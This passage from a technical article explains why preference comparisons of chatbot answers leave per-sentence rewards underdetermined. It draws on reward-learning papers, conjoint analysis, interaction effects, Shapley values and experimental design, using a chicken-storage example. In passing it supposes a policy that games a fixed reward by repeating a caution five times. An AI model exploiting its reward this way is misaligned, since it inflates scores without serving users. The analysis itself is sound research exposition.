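| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Only the rewards of impossible steps |
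| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | The unit and the rewards of impossible steps; in some environments, also everything about the step rewards except their order and which of them are zero |

The table's top row shows that asking raters for scores instead of choices would not solve the problem. Even an exact score for every complete response would not determine how credit is divided among its sentences. Chatbot data determine slightly less than the table suggests, because raters compare only answers to the same prompt, so each prompt can have its own starting value of Φ.

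The results for noisy data assume that choices follow the logit model exactly and that every pair is compared often enough to reveal its true choice probability. Under those assumptions, comparisons of fragments determine every reward, because a single step can be compared with an empty fragment. The empty fragment has a total reward of zero, so the log odds of preferring the step equal the step's reward. In the chicken example, a rater would compare an answer consisting only of "It keeps for three to four days" with a blank one. The sentence should win 88 percent of the time under r and half the time under r′.

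Noiseless comparisons of fragments reveal less, and how much less depends on the environment. In one example from Skalse and colleagues, taking one action is worth exactly as much as taking another action twice, which fixes the ratio of the two rewards. In another, only one step has a nonzero reward, so every positive value for it produces the same order. For noiseless comparisons of whole trajectories, they prove only a lower bound on the ambiguity and note that the ambiguity is greater in some environments.

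A chatbot's answer is finite and normally undiscounted, a case that Lazzati and Metelli (2025) describe in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. In this case, the probability of choosing one trajectory over another constrains the rewards only through the two trajectories' totals. They point out that most reward-learning methods pick an arbitrary reward that fits the data and treat it as the true one. They propose instead choosing whatever has the smallest worst-case loss across all the rewards that fit. That loss can be zero if the purpose is to predict which of two responses a rater will prefer and the data already fix the difference in totals, but not if the purpose is to learn the reward of each sentence, because sets of rewards as different as r and r′ both remain possible.

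### How reward models use this freedom

A standard reward model scores only finished responses during training, but the same network can produce a score at every token. Each token's reward could be the change in score from the previous token. These changes add up to the final score whatever the intermediate scores are, so choices between whole responses don't determine the intermediate scores, just as they don't determine the potential.

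*A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a reward model can minimize its training loss on full responses while giving arbitrary scores to unfinished ones. In the paper's example, the last token earns the entire reward and every other token earns zero. Such a model couldn't guide a chatbot's choice of each next token until the response was about to end.

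The problem also appears in practice. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) trained seven reward models of different sizes on 90 percent of about 80,000 preference pairs and tested them on the rest. The final score was higher for the preferred response in 84 to 94 percent of test pairs. The score halfway through each response was higher for the preferred one in only 48 to 60 percent, where guessing would give 50. Adding two penalties during training raised the halfway figure to between 58 and 89 percent, with almost no change in final accuracy, so the first halves did contain useful information. One penalty discourages differences between intermediate scores and the final score, and the other discourages jumps in score between neighbouring tokens.

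The penalties select one set of token rewards from the many that fit the labels. Ideally, the score at each point in a response becomes the average final score of responses that begin the same way. Nikulkov cautions that this average differs from the intrinsic quality of the unfinished text. It depends on who writes the rest, so the reward for a sentence depends on how likely the writer was to include it. Suppose the correct storage time is worth 2 points and nothing else in the answer varies. If the writer gets it right in half of its answers, the expected score already includes 1 point before the first sentence, and stating the correct storage time adds the other 1. If the writer always gets it right, the expected score includes both points from the start, and stating the storage time adds nothing.

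### Reward or advantage

Another candidate for the value of a step is its optimal advantage, which measures how the step compares with the best one available. Let V(text) be the total reward that the best possible continuation would earn from that point on. When each step has a certain result, the advantage of a step is

A = r + V(after) − V(before)

The best step has an advantage of zero, and every other step has a negative advantage. A segment's regret is the sum of its steps' advantages with the sign reversed. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) point out in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* that the advantage formula is potential shaping with V as the potential.

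The same group had proposed regret as a model of human choices a year earlier, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022). The usual assumption is that people compare segments by the sum of the rewards inside them. In the paper's example, every step in a maze has a reward of −1, so any two segments of two steps each sum to −2, even if one heads towards the goal and the other away from it. The sum model predicts that people will be indifferent between these segments, whereas the regret model predicts that they will prefer the one that approaches the goal. A later section covers the evidence on whether human raters behave this way.

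Knox and colleagues prove that preferences generated by the sum model can fail to identify the reward in three situations. They count a reward as identified if it produces the same best policies as the true one, even if its values for individual steps differ. Potential shaping preserves the best policies, so it doesn't count as a failure. When identification does fail, optimizing the learned reward may produce the wrong behavior.

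Different rewards can explain the same choices when raters choose without noise. Suppose a safe action earns nothing, while a risky one has an even chance of winning 11 points or losing 10. The risky action is better on average, but it would be worse if the prize were 9. In both cases, a rater comparing outcomes prefers the prize to safety and safety to the loss, so the choices can't show which action is better. The same problem can arise without chance. Suppose an agent can finish a task by one step worth −1 or by two steps worth −0.4 each. The longer route is better, but it would be worse if each of its steps were worth −0.6. Raters who see only single steps prefer the milder step either way, so their choices can't show which route is better.

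The sum model also fails in tasks that can end after different numbers of steps, if raters only compare segments of equal length. Adding the same constant to every step's reward changes both totals equally, so it changes no choice, but it can change which policy is best. In the maze, adding 2 changes the reward for each step from -1 to 1, so the best policy is never to reach the goal.

In the remaining situation, each segment is a single step, so the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count, has no effect on choices and can't be recovered from them. Chatbot developers usually treat an entire response as one step, so their comparisons can't show how to weigh a good reply now against a better conversation later.

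The regret model avoids all three failures. Knox and colleagues prove that if raters choose according to regret, unlimited preference data are enough to identify a reward with the same best policies as the true reward, whether or not the choices are noisy. The proof assumes that the data include every possible pair of segments of a given length and that raters can recognize the best decisions.

For complete responses to one prompt, though, the sum and regret models make identical predictions. Knox and colleagues note that this happens when two segments have the same start, the result of each step is certain, and both segments run to the end of the task. Complete responses meet these conditions because they begin from the same prompt, adding a given token to a text always produces the same longer text, and no reward remains after they end.

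Suppose the best possible answer about chicken totals 3, and the best continuation after either of the first two sentences would earn 1 more. The advantages of the three sentences are then 2 + 1 − 3 = 0, 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, and −1 + 0 − 1 = −2. The correct figure gets no credit because the best answer would also include it, and only the bad advice is penalized. The total is −2 instead of 1, but every other answer to the prompt also scores 3 points lower, so the predicted choices are the same.

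A developer who fits token rewards to full responses therefore can't tell from the labels whether the fitted values are rewards or advantages. Knox and colleagues show that using exact advantages as rewards does little harm to the final policy and can even speed up learning, because each step's reward already contains the information needed to act well. But what a zero for the correct figure means about what raters valued is very different depending on whether it is a reward or an advantage.

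### A constant for every token

The constant in the maze example changed no choice because the segments were equally long. Whole responses usually differ in length, so if a response's value is the sum of its token rewards, a bonus for every token favors the longer response. Choices between responses of different lengths can therefore determine the constant.

Knox and colleagues suggest a remedy for tasks of varying length that relies on the same fact. They extend segments past the end of the task with steps whose reward is fixed at zero, so raters' choices also compare ordinary steps with zero-reward steps. In 30 small grid worlds, this moved the highest learned advantage in each state closer to its correct value of zero. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that, in all of its datasets, learning with the sum model produced near-optimal behavior more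 often when artificial preferences over such segments were added. Comparing a short answer with a long one has the same effect, because padding the short one with zero-reward steps would not change its total.

But knowing that raters like longer answers doesn't show that the length bonus is split equally among the tokens. Potential shaping can move the entire bonus for a 200-token answer to its last token.

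If the model averages token rewards instead of adding them, adding 0.01 to every token's reward raises every response's score by 0.01, whatever its length, so no comparison changes. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a language model, describes a preference-training method that derives a reward for each token from the trained model's own probabilities. The method divides the sum of these rewards by the response's length because the gap between two sums would partly reflect the lengths of the responses.

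Averaging doesn't prevent potential shaping, because changes that add up to zero also average to zero. It can also penalize useful additions. If the correct figure is worth 2 and a caution is worth 1, adding the caution to an answer with only the figure lowers the average from 2 to 1.5.

It also matters whether a developer combines rewards by the same rule throughout. Yin and colleagues average the segment rewards when fitting them to the labels, but then train the policy to maximize their sum. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't affect how well the averages fit the labels, but it can change whether the policy gains by writing another segment. If typical segments earn +0.5, the policy gains by writing more of them. If every reward is lowered by 1, those segments earn -0.5 and the policy gains by stopping early.

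Before training the policy, the method subtracts from each segment's reward the estimated mean for segments at the same relative position in a reference dataset, then divides by the standard deviation for that position. The subtraction removes any constant added to the rewards. A segment then earns a positive reward if it scores above the mean for its position. This is a sensible convention, but the raters' choices didn't establish that an average segment is worth zero.

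### Comparing unfinished responses

Comparisons of partial responses can remove the freedom to move credit between tokens. To get these comparisons without new ratings, Rashid and colleagues cut both responses in a pair after the same number of tokens and apply the original label to the shortened pair. If a rater preferred answer A to answer B, the first ten tokens of A count as better than the first ten of B, and the same goes for every other length.

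Given unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the difference between the resulting scores of two openings provably determines how likely it is that, among responses in the dataset, one beginning with the first opening beats one beginning with the second. This fixes a score for every opening without new judgments from raters. An opening can score well because of the responses it tends to appear in. If a strong model starts most of its answers with "Great question!" and a weak one doesn't, the greeting predicts a win and gets a high score, even if raters would prefer the same answers without it.

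Asking raters to judge fragments would add information, but as Rashid and colleagues acknowledge, people find incomplete texts hard to compare, and most preference datasets contain no such judgments. Raters would also have to interpret the question the same way. Someone who reads only "It keeps for three to four days" might judge what the sentence already offers, or how good the finished answer is likely to be. With enough comparisons of either kind, a developer could recover one number for each sentence, but whether that number was a reward or an advantage would depend on which judgment the raters had made.

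### Giving a part one worth everywhere

Conjoint analysts avoid the problem by assuming that an attribute level has the same part-worth in every profile. For example, they assume that breakfast adds as much value to a cheap hotel room as to an expensive one. If the same rule applied to sentences, moving 2 points of reward away from the correct figure in one answer would take 2 points from it in every answer. Such changes would leave the predicted choices the same only if they added up to the same amount in every answer to a prompt. The rank condition rules this out by requiring enough variety in the answers.

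In the chicken example, r assigns 2 to the storage time and 0 to the sealed container, while r′ assigns 0 to both. If these values held everywhere, we could tell r from r′ without asking raters to judge unfinished text. Raters could choose between a complete answer with only the storage time and one with only the container. They would pick the first answer 88 percent of the time under r and half the time under r′.

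A developer can impose a weaker version of the rule by making the reward depend on a short list of features instead of the full preceding text. Skalse and colleagues suggest that if the reward is a weighted sum of features, there may be fewer ways to change it without changing the choices, but they leave this to future work. A large network that reads the full preceding text has no such restriction built in, even if it often treats similar sentences alike.

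Giving each part a fixed worth prevents the model from accounting for context. A caution worth 1 point earns another point each time the answer repeats it, so a policy could raise its reward by giving the same warning five times. A sentence such as "The same applies to leftovers" has no sensible fixed worth, because its value depends on what came before. And if raters value a caution more in some answers than in others, the fitted part-worth will be a mixture of those values and may be wrong for any particular answer.

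## What happens when the worth of a part depends on the other parts?

Suppose raters like a caution next to a correct storage time but dislike it next to a wrong one, where it makes a bad answer sound reliable. These are invented utilities for the four possible answers:

| | No caution | Caution | Worth of the caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong figure | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Correct figure | 2 | 3 | +1 |

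Statisticians call this dependence an interaction. Its size is the gap between the caution's two worths, 1 − (−1) = 2. The dependence runs both ways, since a correct figure is worth 2 in an answer without a caution and 4 in an answer with one. An additive model can't produce this pattern, but a model with one extra term can:

U = 2 × figure − 1 × caution + 2 × figure × caution

Here "figure" is 1 if the storage time is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and "caution" is 1 if the answer contains a caution and 0 if it doesn't. The coefficient of −1 is the caution's worth when the figure is wrong, because a wrong figure is coded as 0. An analyst who coded a correct figure as 0 would get a coefficient of +1 for the caution from the same choices. The choice of reference level for one attribute has no effect on another's apparent worth in an additive model, but when the two interact, it can change whether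 that worth seems positive or negative.

To give the caution a single value, we have to average its worth across answers. If 90 percent of answers have the correct figure, the average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. If half of them do, it is 0, even though the raters' tastes are the same.

Averages like this cause problems in training because training changes the mix of answers. A developer who collects comparisons from an early model that is right half the time will conclude that cautions are worth nothing. Once the policy is right 90 percent of the time, cautions are worth 0.8 on average, but the reward for them is still zero. A developer could also make the opposite mistake by estimating 0.8 from a strong model's answers to easy questions, then using that reward to train on harder questions that the policy gets wrong half the time.

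Rewarding every caution by its average value sacrifices some utility, even when the average is up to date. If 90 percent of answers are correct, a policy that earns 0.8 for each caution will add one to every answer. This raises average utility by 0.8, whereas adding cautions only to correct answers would raise it by 0.9. If half the answers are correct, the gains are 0 and 0.5, respectively. A fixed reward for cautions can't train a policy to use the better strategy, even if the policy can often detect when its answer is doubtful.

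### More terms than data

There are too many interactions between parts to estimate them all. Twenty parts that are each present or absent have 190 pairwise interactions, 1,140 three-way ones, and more than a million terms of all orders. The credit-card study's twelve attributes, with 35 levels in total, have more than 200 pairwise interaction terms, while ratings of 64 profiles give at most 63 independent differences. A researcher with so few profiles has to assume that most interactions are zero.

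If the assumption is wrong, the missing interactions end up in the estimates for individual attributes. A standard example is the half-fraction of three two-level attributes, which NIST's *Confounding (also called aliasing)*, a page of the US standards agency's statistics handbook, describes. Three such attributes have eight combinations, and the researcher tests only four. In the chicken example, the four might be these, with utilities from the first table and a source that raters don't care about at all:

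| Correct figure | Caution | Source | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes | 0 |
| Yes | No | No | 2 |
| No | Yes | No | −1 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |

Of the four answers, the two with a source have an average utility of 1.5 and the two without one have an average of 0.5, so the source appears to be worth 1 point. All of that difference comes from the interaction between the figure and the caution, because the source is present exactly when the answer has both of them or neither. This happens even though each part appears in two of the four answers and no two parts are correlated.

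An additive logit model would fit choices among these four answers perfectly, with part-worths of 3 for the figure, 0 for the caution and 1 for the source. The values for the figure and the caution are correct averages over the four answers, but the value for the source is spurious. More labels on the same kinds of pair wouldn't correct it, just as they wouldn't help with parts that always occur together.

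Statisticians call the two effects aliases. In NIST's notation, the estimate of c₃, the effect of the third attribute, is really an estimate of c₃ + c₁₂, where c₁₂ is the interaction of the other two. Each of the three attributes has such an alias. Researchers who use this design assume "sparsity of effects", meaning that interactions are small compared with the effects of single attributes. A researcher who doubts this can also test the other half of the combinations, as NIST demonstrates for a design with four attributes. In a typical design that tests a quarter of the 64 combinations of six two-level attributes, the aliases of single effects are only interactions of three attributes, which are often smaller.

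Preference data for chatbots can contain the same confusion by accident. If a model tends to name its source in answers that have both a correct figure and a caution, a reward model may learn to score answers higher for naming a source. The next section covers how to choose responses that separate such effects.

### An average that needs no additive model

A researcher who can't estimate all the interactions can still average over them. In 2014, Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto proposed the average marginal component effect (AMCE) for this purpose in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*. To calculate it in full for a candidate's income, a researcher would start with a rich candidate and an opponent, each with a particular set of other attributes, and find the probability that voters choose the rich candidate. The researcher would then subtract the probability that voters choose a poor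 but otherwise identical candidate over the same opponent. Finally, the researcher would repeat this for every combination of the other attributes and average the differences, weighting each combination by how often it occurs.

Nobody could carry out all those comparisons. In one of their experiments, 311 respondents judged 1,733 pairs of imaginary presidential candidates, whose eight attributes allowed 186,624 possible profiles. But assigning attributes independently at random makes the full calculation unnecessary, because it gives rich and poor candidates the same mix of other attributes on average. So the AMCE of being rich rather than poor is the share of rich profiles that respondents chose minus the share of poor ones. By the same subtraction, being Mormon rather than having no religion lowered a candidate's chance of winning a pair by 14 percentage points.

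This calculation doesn't assume that respondents add up part-worths. Even if they reject every candidate who fails some test, or decide on a single attribute and ignore the rest, the difference in shares is still an unbiased estimate of the average effect. Hainmueller and colleagues contrast this with the usual approach in economics and marketing, where the estimates are valid only if the assumed model of choice is true.

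Their proof does need three assumptions about the experiment:

- **Stability and no carryover.** A respondent's choice depends only on the profiles in the current pair, and not on earlier or later pairs. In a second experiment, about immigrants applying to enter the United States, the penalty for needing an interpreter ranged from 0.13 to 0.19 across five rounds, and a formal test found no significant change.
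- **No profile-order effects.** Swapping the positions of the two profiles on the screen doesn't change which one the respondent picks.
- **Randomization.** The attributes are independent of how respondents would choose, and every combination that enters the average has some chance of appearing.

Raters of chatbot answers might satisfy the first two assumptions, and a developer can check both. Ordinary preference data violate the third, randomization, because the language model that wrote the answers determined which ones included a caution. If the model includes cautions mainly in correct answers, answers with cautions will win more often simply because more of them are correct. A developer could restore randomization by drawing a random specification for each answer and having a model write to it, much as Brauner's survey platform does with its scenarios. This works only if the model follows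 the specification without changing anything else.

Randomization also lets researchers estimate particular interactions. In the immigration experiment, being a doctor rather than a janitor raised the chance of admission by 22 percentage points among immigrants with no plans to look for work, but by only 7 points among those who already had a contract with an employer. Hainmueller and colleagues suggest that respondents used the profession to guess who might need public benefits. Each estimate has a standard error of 6 points, so the 15-point difference is only suggestive.

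Parts can also interact in their effect on an answer's chance of winning without interacting in utility. Under an additive logit model, one more point of utility raises that chance from 0.50 to 0.73 if the answer was level with its rival, but only from 0.95 to 0.98 if it was already 3 points ahead. A developer therefore can't score an answer by adding up AMCEs as if they were part-worths. AMCEs are also averages over people, which raises other problems that a later section covers.

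### Which responses to average over

The AMCE is an average over profiles, so it depends on which profiles the researcher includes. Hainmueller and colleagues recommended weighting every combination equally by default, but said researchers should justify their weights, since someone could pick ones that exaggerate an effect.

Few researchers followed the second part of that advice. De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai, in *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, reviewed articles in political science journals from 2014 to 2018 and found that 88 percent used a uniform distribution. Less than 4 percent gave a theoretical reason in the main text for their choice of distribution.

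They show that the gap between a uniform average and an average over some target population depends on the interactions and on the difference between the two distributions. If either is zero, so is the gap. For the caution, the interaction is 2 and the share of answers with a correct figure differs by 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, so the gap is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. The AMCE also shifts with the distribution. If half of all answers contain a caution, independently of the figure, then the caution's AMCE is 0 when half the figures are correct and about 0.18 when 90 percent are.

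De la Cuesta and colleagues reanalyzed a survey by Ono and Burden in which 1,583 respondents each judged ten pairs of political candidates with thirteen attributes. The survey made every value of an attribute equally likely, which produced unrealistic candidates. Two-thirds of its Republicans were pro-choice or neutral on abortion, whereas the researchers counted one pro-choice and two neutral legislators among 296 Republicans in the 115th Congress. Under the uniform distribution, being a woman changed a congressional candidate's chance of winning by −0.09 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. That estimate had averaged a disadvantage and an advantage. The effect was −1.98 points when attributes were distributed as they are among real Republican legislators, and +5.69 points when they were distributed as they are among real Democrats.

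These two estimates come from experiments simulated using a model with all pairwise interactions, which de la Cuesta and colleagues had fitted to the original answers. A direct reanalysis of those answers put the Democratic effect at 6.17 points, but with a much wider margin of error, as expected with 583 pairwise interactions among the thirteen attributes. The profiles of presidential candidates were just as unrealistic, but gender hardly interacted with the other attributes, and the estimates barely changed.

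The proposed remedy is the population AMCE, which averages over a target distribution that the researcher states and defends. There are three ways to build it into an experiment:

| Design | What the computer draws | What the researcher needs |
|---|---|---|
| Joint population | Whole profiles, as often as they occur in the target population | The frequency of every combination |
| Marginal population | Each attribute separately, at its frequency in the target population | Separate frequencies, and no interactions among three or more attributes |
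| Mixed | The main attributes uniformly, the rest as in the target population | The frequency of every combination of the other attributes |

If the data already exist, the researcher can reweight them. Suppose half of the answers in a dataset have the correct figure, but a developer wants to know what the caution is worth under a policy that gets the figure right 90 percent of the time. Each correct answer then gets a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and each wrong one a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. These unequal weights make the estimate less precise. By the formula that de la Cuesta and colleagues use for effective sample size, 1,000 answers with these weights are as informative as about 610 with equal weights. Reweighting also requires someone to know which figures are correct, and it can't add combinations that never occurred in the data.

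Politicians exist before the survey, but the relevant population for a reward is the responses the policy will write, and those depend on the reward. A developer who rewards cautions gets more of them, and perhaps answers made up almost entirely of cautions, which raters never saw. The developer can collect new comparisons as the policy changes and re-estimate the average each time. Another option, which De la Cuesta and colleagues suggest for cases without a natural population, is to report the effect under several distributions. For the caution, that might mean reporting an effect of 0 at 50 percent correct, 0.8 at 90 percent and 1 at 100 percent.

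A reward that depends on the rest of the answer avoids the averaging. If the caution gets a reward of +1 beside a correct figure and −1 beside a wrong one, those values stay correct even if the mix of answers changes. But it is then hard to learn all the conditions that affect a part's value.

### How sentences interact

In text, those conditions often concern what other sentences mean. The table below gives invented utilities for pairs of sentences that interact in four common ways. The interaction is the utility of the two sentences together minus the sum of their separate utilities.

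| Kind | First sentence alone | Second sentence alone | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | "Refrigerate it within two hours." (1) | "Don't leave it out for more than two hours." (1) | 1 | −1 |
| Contradiction | "It keeps for three days at most." (2) | "It is fine for four days." (2) | 1 | −3 |
| Fatal error | "It keeps for three to four days." (2) | "If it smells fine, it is still safe." (−1) | −1 | −2 |
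| Premise and conclusion | "Some bacterial toxins survive cooking." (0.5) | "So reheating won't make old chicken safe." (0.5) | 2 | +1 |

An additive model fails differently in each row. It would add value each time a caution is repeated. It would score the contradictory answer at 4, although a reader can't tell which limit to follow. Correct sentences could offset the dangerous advice, even for a rater who rejects any answer that might make someone ill. And the model would give a conclusion the same value even with no argument behind it.

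Fatal errors can also involve many parts at once. For example, a mathematical solution might be worth 1 if every step is right and 0 otherwise. Its utility is then the product of the steps, each coded as 1 for right and 0 for wrong. With three steps, the only nonzero term is the three-way interaction, which a model limited to individual steps and pairs of steps would leave out.

If a solution counts only when every step is right, the average worth of getting one step right is the probability that all the others are right. For a policy that gets each step right half the time, independently, a step in a three-step solution is worth 0.25 on average. If the policy improves to 90 percent per step, that rises to 0.81. In a ten-step solution, the same improvement raises a step's average worth from about 0.002 to 0.39, although the rule for judging solutions hasn't changed.

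### Bundles of products

Market researchers encountered a version of this problem when studying people who choose several items together, such as magazines, records or a week's yogurt. The value of a second strawberry yogurt depends on what is already in the basket. A response made of sentences is more like a bundle of items than like a credit card, because the items in a bundle are separate things with their own attributes.

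Peter Farquhar and Vithala Rao proposed an early model in 1976 in *A Balance Model for Evaluating Subsets of Multiattributed Items* and applied it to sets of television shows. As Kwak, Duvvuri and Russell (2015) explain in *An Analysis of Assortment Choice in Grocery Retailing*, the value of a bundle in this model depends on its average for attributes where more is better, and on its variance for attributes where variety is better. For example, a viewer might want every show to be well made but prefer a mix of comedy and news.

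The variance captures interactions between parts without a separate term for each pair. Suppose an answer has four sentences, and an analyst codes each as 1 if it is a warning and 0 if it gives other information. Changing a sentence into a warning raises the variance from 0 to about 0.19 if none of the other three are warnings, but lowers it from about 0.19 to 0 if all of them are. If raters like variety, the change adds to the answer's value in the first case and reduces it in the second. The model needs only one or two weights for each attribute, however many sentences there are, and Farquhar and Rao could estimate it from a small number of judgments by linear programming.

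However, the researcher must know which attributes matter and how to code them for every item. Kwak and colleagues say this makes such models unsuitable for grocery data, where an exhaustive list of features rarely exists. It rarely exists for sentences either. A variance is also too crude for some of the interactions in the table above, because it can show that two sentences differ but not that they contradict each other.

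*A general choice model for bundles with multiple-category products* (Chung and Rao, 2003) extended this scheme to bundles of different kinds of products, where some attributes apply to every item and others don't. For example, a computer and a printer can be compared on reliability, but only the printer has a printing speed. The model outperformed models that ignored both this distinction and differences among respondents. An AI response also has both kinds of attributes, since clarity applies to every sentence but correct arithmetic applies only to some.

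Kwak and colleagues did without a list of attributes and gave each pair of items its own term:

U(bundle) = sum of π for each item + sum of θ for each pair

Here π is an item's own value and θ is the interaction between two items. θ is positive for complements, such as the premise and its conclusion, and negative for substitutes, such as the two versions of one caution. The model requires θ to be symmetric, so item A affects the value of B as much as B affects the value of A. Kwak and colleagues note that this fits consumers who care only about which items end up in the basket, not the order in which they picked them.

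Readers care about the order of the parts. For example, "So reheating won't make old chicken safe" reads oddly if it comes before its premise. An older model by Harlam and Lodish is closer to text in this respect, because the probability of choosing each product depends on the products already selected. Store records don't show the order in which shoppers filled their baskets, so Harlam and Lodish had to assume that people picked their favorites first. With text, that assumption isn't needed because the order is visible.

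The number of possible bundles is a harder obstacle, since M items can form 2^M of them. *Bundle Choice Model with Endogenous Regressors* (2024) reports that most empirical studies cover only two or three products. Those products also recur in thousands of purchases, while most sentences in a chatbot's answers don't recur that often, so θ would have to come from a model that predicts how two sentences will interact from their meanings.

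### Dividing an interaction

Even if a developer knew the value of every combination of sentences, a dense reward would still need one number per sentence, so someone would have to decide how to divide the value that comes from interactions between sentences. In the table above, the premise and the conclusion are worth 0.5 each on their own and 2 together, so one point comes only from having both.

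The best-known rule for dividing it is the Shapley value from game theory, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in the early 1950s as a way to share a group's earnings among its members. Each member's share is the amount it adds on joining the group, averaged over every possible order of joining. If the premise comes first, it adds 0.5 and the conclusion adds 1.5. If the conclusion comes first, the numbers are reversed, so each sentence has a Shapley value of 1.

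*SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) turns Shapley values into rewards for language models. It splits a response into tokens, phrases or sentences and uses a reward model to score versions of the response with some pieces missing. The model then receives each piece's Shapley value as a reward at the end of that piece. Twenty sentences have more than a million subsets, so the method approximates the values by treating groups of neighboring pieces as blocks. *ShapE-GRPO* (2026) uses Shapley values to divide a shared reward among a set of candidate responses.

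Cao and colleagues call the resulting division fair and principled because Shapley values satisfy certain axioms. The shares add up to the total, a piece that never adds anything gets nothing, and pieces that contribute equally get equal rewards. *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (2025) explains that these axioms force an equal split of any surplus that exists only when all the members of a group are present. A further axiom lets one add up the shares from separate surpluses, so the equal split applies to every interaction in a response.

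An equal split is only one convention. *Beyond Shapley Values* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier, 2025) describes a family of rules that divide each surplus by any chosen set of weights. The premise could receive anything from 0.5 to 1.5, and the conclusion would get the rest of the 2 points. One could argue for giving the extra point to the premise because it provides the explanation, or to the conclusion because it tells the reader what to do. Raters' choices can't settle this, even if the raters compare every subset of the sentences, because all the rules start from the same utilities.

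Cao and colleagues also prove that their rewards leave the optimal policy unchanged. But as with any potential shaping, this is also true of every other way of dividing the same total, including giving the whole surplus to the conclusion.

Il Idrissi and colleagues argue that the choice of rule matters less than the choice of value function, the score for each incomplete set of parts. Cao and colleagues replace missing parts with blank spaces, but write that ideally they would keep the chosen parts and let the policy rewrite the others. The two methods can give very different results. Take an answer with a correct figure and a caution, worth 3 in the first table of this section, and suppose that the policy includes a caution in half of its answers. If it also gets the figure right half the time, rewriting gives the figure a Shapley value of 1.75 and the caution 0.25. If it gets the figure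 right 90 percent of the time, the values are 0.35 and 0.45. The caution then has a higher value than the correct figure, although the answer and the raters' preferences are the same. With blank spaces, the values would depend on how the reward model scores incomplete text, which its training on complete responses may not have taught it to do.

A part can also receive credit because it is correlated with another part that matters. Il Idrissi and colleagues give an example in which a model's output is X₁ + X₂, and a third variable, X₃, has no effect on the output but has a correlation of ρ with X₁. When they use Shapley values to divide the variance of the output, X₃ receives a share of ρ²/4, which is 16 percent when the correlation is 0.8. A different rule, which divides the variance in proportion to what the variables explain, gives X₃ nothing. If a developer scored incomplete answers by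 what typically goes with the parts that remain, a stock phrase that usually accompanies correct answers could earn credit in the same way.

A developer who wants to edit a response can ask how much utility it would lose without a given sentence, and this question has a definite answer. Deleting the conclusion lowers the utility from 2 to 0.5, a loss of 1.5, and deleting the premise lowers it by the same amount. The two losses add up to 3, more than the utility of the whole response, so they can't be shares of it. But they correctly predict the effect of deleting either sentence, whereas the Shapley value of 1 for each sentence understates it.

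## What must vary between the responses that are compared?

The rank condition sets only a minimum for how the responses in a dataset must differ. A developer with a limited budget also needs to know which differences give a precise estimate with few labels. Survey designers have worked this out for experiments in which they control every attribute. But in most preference data for chatbots, a language model writes both responses and nobody decides how they will differ.

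### How much one comparison reveals

Take two answers with the difference vector d, and let p be the probability that the first one wins under the logit model. Statisticians measure what a label on this pair reveals about the part-worths by its Fisher information:

p(1 − p) · d dᵀ

The term d dᵀ is a square table in which each entry is the product of two entries of d. If one answer has the correct figure and the caution and the other has the correct figure and the filler, d is (0, 1, 0, −1). The table then has zeros in every row and column for the figure and the source, so the label gives information only about the caution's value minus the filler's.

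The factor p(1 − p) depends on how far apart the answers are in utility:

| Utility gap | Chance that the better answer wins | p(1 − p) | Labels needed, relative to a gap of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.197 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.105 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.045 | 5.5 |

Raters nearly always pick the better answer when the gap is 3, and about as often when it is 4. The label on such a pair is easy to predict, so we learn little from it.

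The information matrix of the whole dataset is the sum of the tables for all the labelled pairs. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, represent the remaining uncertainty as an ellipsoid around the estimated part-worths. A D-optimal design is the set of pairs that maximizes the determinant of the information matrix and so minimizes the ellipsoid's volume. If the differences don't span the space of parts, the determinant is zero and the ellipsoid is infinitely long in at least one direction. An A-optimal design instead minimizes the average variance of the separate estimates.

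The best design depends on the part-worths themselves. Suppose, for example, that a developer wants to estimate only the worths of the figure and the caution, and splits the labels evenly between two kinds of pair. The last two columns give the determinant, up to a factor shared by all three designs.

| First kind of pair | Second kind of pair | If both parts are worth 0 | If they are worth 2 and 1 |
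|---|---|---|---|
| Figure against neither | Caution against neither | 0.063 | 0.021 |
| Both against neither | Figure against caution | 0.250 | 0.036 |
| Caution against neither | Figure against caution | 0.063 | 0.039 |

With two part-worths, the determinant grows with the square of the number of labels. If raters didn't care about either part, the second design would therefore need only half as many labels as the others. But since an answer with both parts beats an answer with neither 95 percent of the time, half of the second design's labels add little information, and the third design is slightly better. If raters were twice as consistent, with part-worths of 4 and 2, the second design would need more than three times as many labels as the third. In *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis*, Hauser and Toubia (2005) prove more generally that in A-optimal designs,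 the options should be closer in utility when respondents are more accurate.

### Four principles that conflict

Huber and Zwerina (1996), in *The importance of utility balance in efficient choice designs*, set out four properties that make a choice experiment efficient:

- Orthogonality: the levels of different attributes vary independently of one another.
- Level balance: each level of an attribute appears equally often.
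- Minimal overlap: the options in a choice share as few levels as possible, because a shared level cancels.
- Utility balance: the options in a choice are about equally attractive.

Designers had traditionally assumed that all part-worths were zero. Under that assumption, every option is equally likely to be chosen, so utility balance is automatic and a design needs only the first three properties. Huber and Zwerina argued that a designer who has reasonable guesses about the part-worths can use them to learn more from each choice.

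The price is some of the other three properties. Suppose the figure is worth 2, the caution 1 and the source 0.5, and the developer wants pairs of answers that differ in all three parts. There are four such pairs:

| First answer | Second answer | Utility gap |
|---|---|---|
| Figure, caution, source | None of the three | 3.5 |
| Figure, caution | Source | 2.5 |
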